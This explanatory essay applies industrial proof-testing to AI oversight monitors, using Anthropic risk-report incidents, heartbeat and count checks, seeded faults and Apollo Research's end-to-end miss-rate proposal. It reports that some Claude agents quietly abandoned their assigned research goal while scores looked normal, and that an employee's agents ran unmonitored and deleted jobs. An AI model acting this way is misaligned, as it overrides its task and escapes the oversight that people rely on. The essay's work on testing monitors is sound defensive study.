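The same risk report describes other failures that Anthropic found by accident. Filters meant to remove certain research transcripts from training data did not work for several model generations. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered this while investigating a recent model's worrying behaviour. In another case, an employee's agents were running outside the monitoring system on a cluster with very sensitive resources. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic learned about them because one of the agents deleted many jobs.

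An outside reader of the risk report would be unlikely to find such failures first. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different section, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers can challenge the company's reasoning this way, but someone has to test the live system to show that a filter is off.

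### Proof tests

Chemical plants have the same problem with safeguards that stand idle until an emergency. An emergency valve can rust open and go unnoticed for months, because production carries on normally until somebody needs to close it. Engineers therefore run periodic checks, called proof tests, to find hidden failures. In *Proof Testing*, Green (2016) says that a test should cover every element of the safeguard, from the sensor through the control logic to the valve. For example, pressing a button that lights the alarm lamp tests only the lamp.

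Let λ now be the number of times a year that the safeguard fails, and τ (tau) the time between tests in years. Each failure lasts half an interval on average, for the reason given earlier for faults, so the safeguard is unavailable for about

λτ/2

of the time. The table applies this to a monitor that fails silently once in five years, or λ = 0.2, assuming that every test is perfect and repairs are immediate.

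| Time between tests | Share of time the monitor is off | Time off per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 37 days |
| One month | 0.8% | 3 days |
| One week | 0.2% | 17 hours |
| One day | 0.03% | 2.4 hours |

Like the earlier cost formula, this one runs slightly high at long intervals. The exact figure for yearly tests is 9.4%.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that good practice requires plants to calculate a safeguard's average probability of failing when needed and show that it is low enough for the risk. The AI developers discussed here have not published such a figure for their monitors. To calculate one, a developer would need a record of how often its monitors have failed.

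### Tests that miss some failures

Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a perfect test must match the conditions of a real emergency and reveal every hidden failure without causing new ones, and that repairs must leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to the truth.

For AI monitors, the weakest assumption is often that a test will detect any failure. If Anthropic had tested its biological filters every day on its public chatbot, the filters could have passed every test while they were off for contractors. A test may also cause a failure, for instance if an engineer turns off blocking to run it and forgets to turn it back on.

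Valve Magazine (2017) gives an industrial example. A test that only confirms that a valve can move through its full range reveals about 70% of its dangerous failures, and possibly far fewer if the valve also has to shut tightly. The remaining failures last until somebody replaces or thoroughly overhauls the valve. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* adds the two parts together. If the test can reveal a share *k* of failures, and *L* is the time in years until replacement or overhaul, the safeguard is unavailable for about

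*k*λτ/2 + (1 − *k*)λ*L*/2

The next table uses the same monitor and assumes that engineers rebuild it every two years.

| Share of failures the test can reveal | Yearly test | Monthly test | Daily test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% off | 0.8% off | 0.03% off |
| 95% | 10.5% off | 1.8% off | 1.0% off |
| 70% | 13% off | 6.6% off | 6.0% off |

If a test reveals only 70% of failures, running it daily instead of monthly barely reduces downtime. Switching to a monthly test that reveals 95% of failures cuts downtime by almost three-quarters. For a monitor, the better test might send the test item through every product and internal tool instead of just the main one.

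### One cause that disables several monitors

A second monitor seems to solve the problem, since both would have to be off at once. If each fails once in five years and engineers test both on the same day each month, independent failures would leave both off for only about 50 minutes a year. But failures can share a cause, such as a wrong setting, an expired password or a full disk. Engineers write β (beta) for the share of failures that disable both safeguards. Both are then off for about

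(1 − β)²(λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

of the time. The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap. The second covers shared causes, and it has the same form as the formula for a single monitor. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both monitors are off for about eight hours a year instead of 50 minutes.

In the contractor case, one setting turned off both the blocking and the log that could have revealed it was off. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on a software blog, recommends keeping logging separate, so that engineers can turn off blocking for a test without losing the flags. With separate logging, reviewers might have seen the contractors' flags within days. Engineers can also discover a failure shared by two monitors in half the time if they test one at the start of the month and the other in the middle, provided they check both whenever either fails.

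### Heartbeats and counts

Operators can use three tests that reveal different failures. The simplest is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every minute or so. A separate system must raise the alarm if the signal stops, because a crashed server can't report its own crash. A heartbeat takes few resources and can reveal a crash within minutes, but the monitor may keep sending it while examining no traffic.

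It therefore also helps to compare the number of outputs the AI system produced each day with the number the monitor examined. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, and the filters examined none of them. Comparing the two figures could have revealed the failure on the first day.

The first number has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the usage records of the servers that run the model. A count of traffic only on platforms the operator already knew it should monitor would have left out the contractors, as the February risk report did. A complete count could also have exposed the employee's unmonitored agents before one of them deleted anything. In September, Anthropic said it had expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

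A monitor can also check everything but measure the wrong thing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents were supposed to find new techniques for safety research. One had misgivings, decided only to refine existing techniques, and recorded its decision in a shared notebook. Others followed its example. The automated scores still looked normal, and staff learned of the decision three days later, when slow progress led someone to open the notebook.

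### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a fault that somebody deliberately inserts to test whether monitors and reviewers catch it. Suppose the retailer inserts 100 wrong answers about returns into the traffic over a month, and its monitor flags 85. The estimated miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 23%. The retailer has to keep a secret list of the inserted answers so that it can score the test and make sure none reaches a customer.

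The seeded fault should enter the system where real traffic does. When Anthropic made the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model less restrictive, it verified that the new version would still generally respond to harmful content, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That check is necessary, but it does not show that every platform sends its traffic through the classifier. A forbidden request sent from an ordinary contractor account would have tested both the classifier's response and whether traffic reached it. The test would have failed in May 2025 if the model had answered the request.

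Two older fields routinely use seeded faults, and one of them is airport security. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. The screeners know that they will be tested, but not when. The agency also has to collect the results, and in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that its data from these tests were incomplete.

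American clinical laboratories have to analyse test samples alongside their patients' samples without knowing the correct results, and can face sanctions if they do badly. For many tests, they receive five of these samples three times a year. Fifteen samples a year are enough to expose a serious problem but not a moderate one. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a laboratory that gets all 15 right could still have an error rate of up to 18%.

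Laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests, which can make the results look better than everyday work. In a study of 13 laboratories that tested urine for drugs, published in 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone disguised their test samples as ordinary patients' samples. Depending on the laboratory, technicians missed between 11% and 94% of the samples with barbiturates, and between 19% and 100% of those with amphetamines. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

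Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded faults probably overstate detection in AI oversight too, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the seeded faults as seeded, and catch 90% of those but only 60% of all other faults, including real ones. The measured miss rate would be 25%, but the miss rate for real faults would be 40%.

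An operator can reduce this bias by copying real past faults and inserting them at irregular times. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests. If they can't tell seeded faults from real ones, the measured miss rate is more credible. Reviewers should treat every suspicious item as real until someone confirms it was a test, or they may dismiss a real fault as another test.

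### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Seeded faults measure only how well a monitor catches the faults somebody thought to insert. To find unexpected faults, a person has to read a random sample of the outputs the monitor did not flag.

The retailer's monitor leaves 9,425 answers unflagged on a normal day. Suppose the supervisor reads 1,000 of them, which takes a full working day, and finds two faulty answers. That suggests about 19 missed faults among all 9,425. The monitor caught 80 faults, so its estimated miss rate is 19 out of 99, or 19%. Because this estimate is based on only two faulty answers, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 46%. If she did this for ten days and found 20 faulty answers, the range would narrow to about 13% to 27%.

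For very rare faults, which no practical sample can find, seeded faults have to do most of the work.

The sample also has to include outputs that the monitor never examined. Anthropic's internal monitors skip steps in which an agent uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't do harm. thezvi objects that no area should be completely exempt, and proposes giving every output a small random chance of examination, however harmless it looks. This seems right, and it need not take much of reviewers' time. By reading even 20 random items a month from the exempt traffic, they could discover that a category was no longer harmless, though only if the change affected a large share of it.

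The next table compares the three tests.

| Hidden failure | Heartbeat and count | Seeded faults | Random reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor has crashed | Reveal it within minutes | Reveal it at the next test | Reveals it slowly, if at all |
| The monitor is off on one platform | Reveal it if the count includes that platform | Reveal it if a fault enters there | Reveals it only if faults are common there |
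| The monitor runs but flags nothing | Don't reveal it | Reveal it | Reveals it if faults are common |
| The monitor misses an unforeseen type of fault | Don't reveal it | Don't reveal it | Reveals it if that type is common |
| Reviewers dismiss real flags | Don't reveal it | Reveal it if the faults reach reviewers | Doesn't reveal it, because these items have flags |

### Faults that both monitors and people miss

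In November 2026, Apollo Research proposed a measure that would cover the whole process. Pistillo and colleagues describe a tester who would plant faults, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all of a company's AI agent activity. The measure would be the share of these faults that both the monitors and the human reviewers missed.

A developer that seeded 200 faults might get these results:

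| What happened to the fault | Number |
|---|---|
| It was in an area without a monitor | 10 |
| The monitor did not flag it | 38 |
| A filter or summary left it out | 52 |
| A reviewer dismissed it | 10 |
| A reviewer recognised it | 90 |

The end-to-end miss rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%. A test of the monitor alone would have shown a miss rate of 20%, and a test of the reviewers alone 10%. The developer can also use the breakdown to decide what to fix first, which in this case is the filter.

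Anthropic's second-stage filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two cases it also removed most of the real faults. Anthropic could learn this only by running known faults through the filter.

Developers have tested the automated stages much more than the human one. Apollo Research has placed faults of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test two automated reviewers, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. The specialists who read the flags remain untested.

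Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to turn their proposal into a reporting standard, and independent assessors to examine the companies' results. Apollo Research runs such tests, so it could benefit from this requirement. But outside assessors are useful because a company that chooses its own seeded faults can lower its miss rate by choosing easy ones. Even with honest testers, two companies' rates would be comparable only if their seeded faults were equally hard to find.

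The proposal also covers decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run. Testers would have AI agents submit deliberately flawed plans and measure how many the responsible people overruled. An operator would have to make sure nobody carried out a flawed plan that got approved.

The missing test of human reviewers need not take much extra time. A developer that already seeds faults to test its monitor can leave the flagged transcripts in the reviewers' queue instead of removing them. For a team that reads 50 real transcripts a week, ten seeded ones at ten minutes each would add less than two hours of reading, and the developer would have about 500 results after a year. It would still have to put some seeded faults directly into the queue, because the monitor flags only those it can detect, and people may also find the ones it misses harder to spot.
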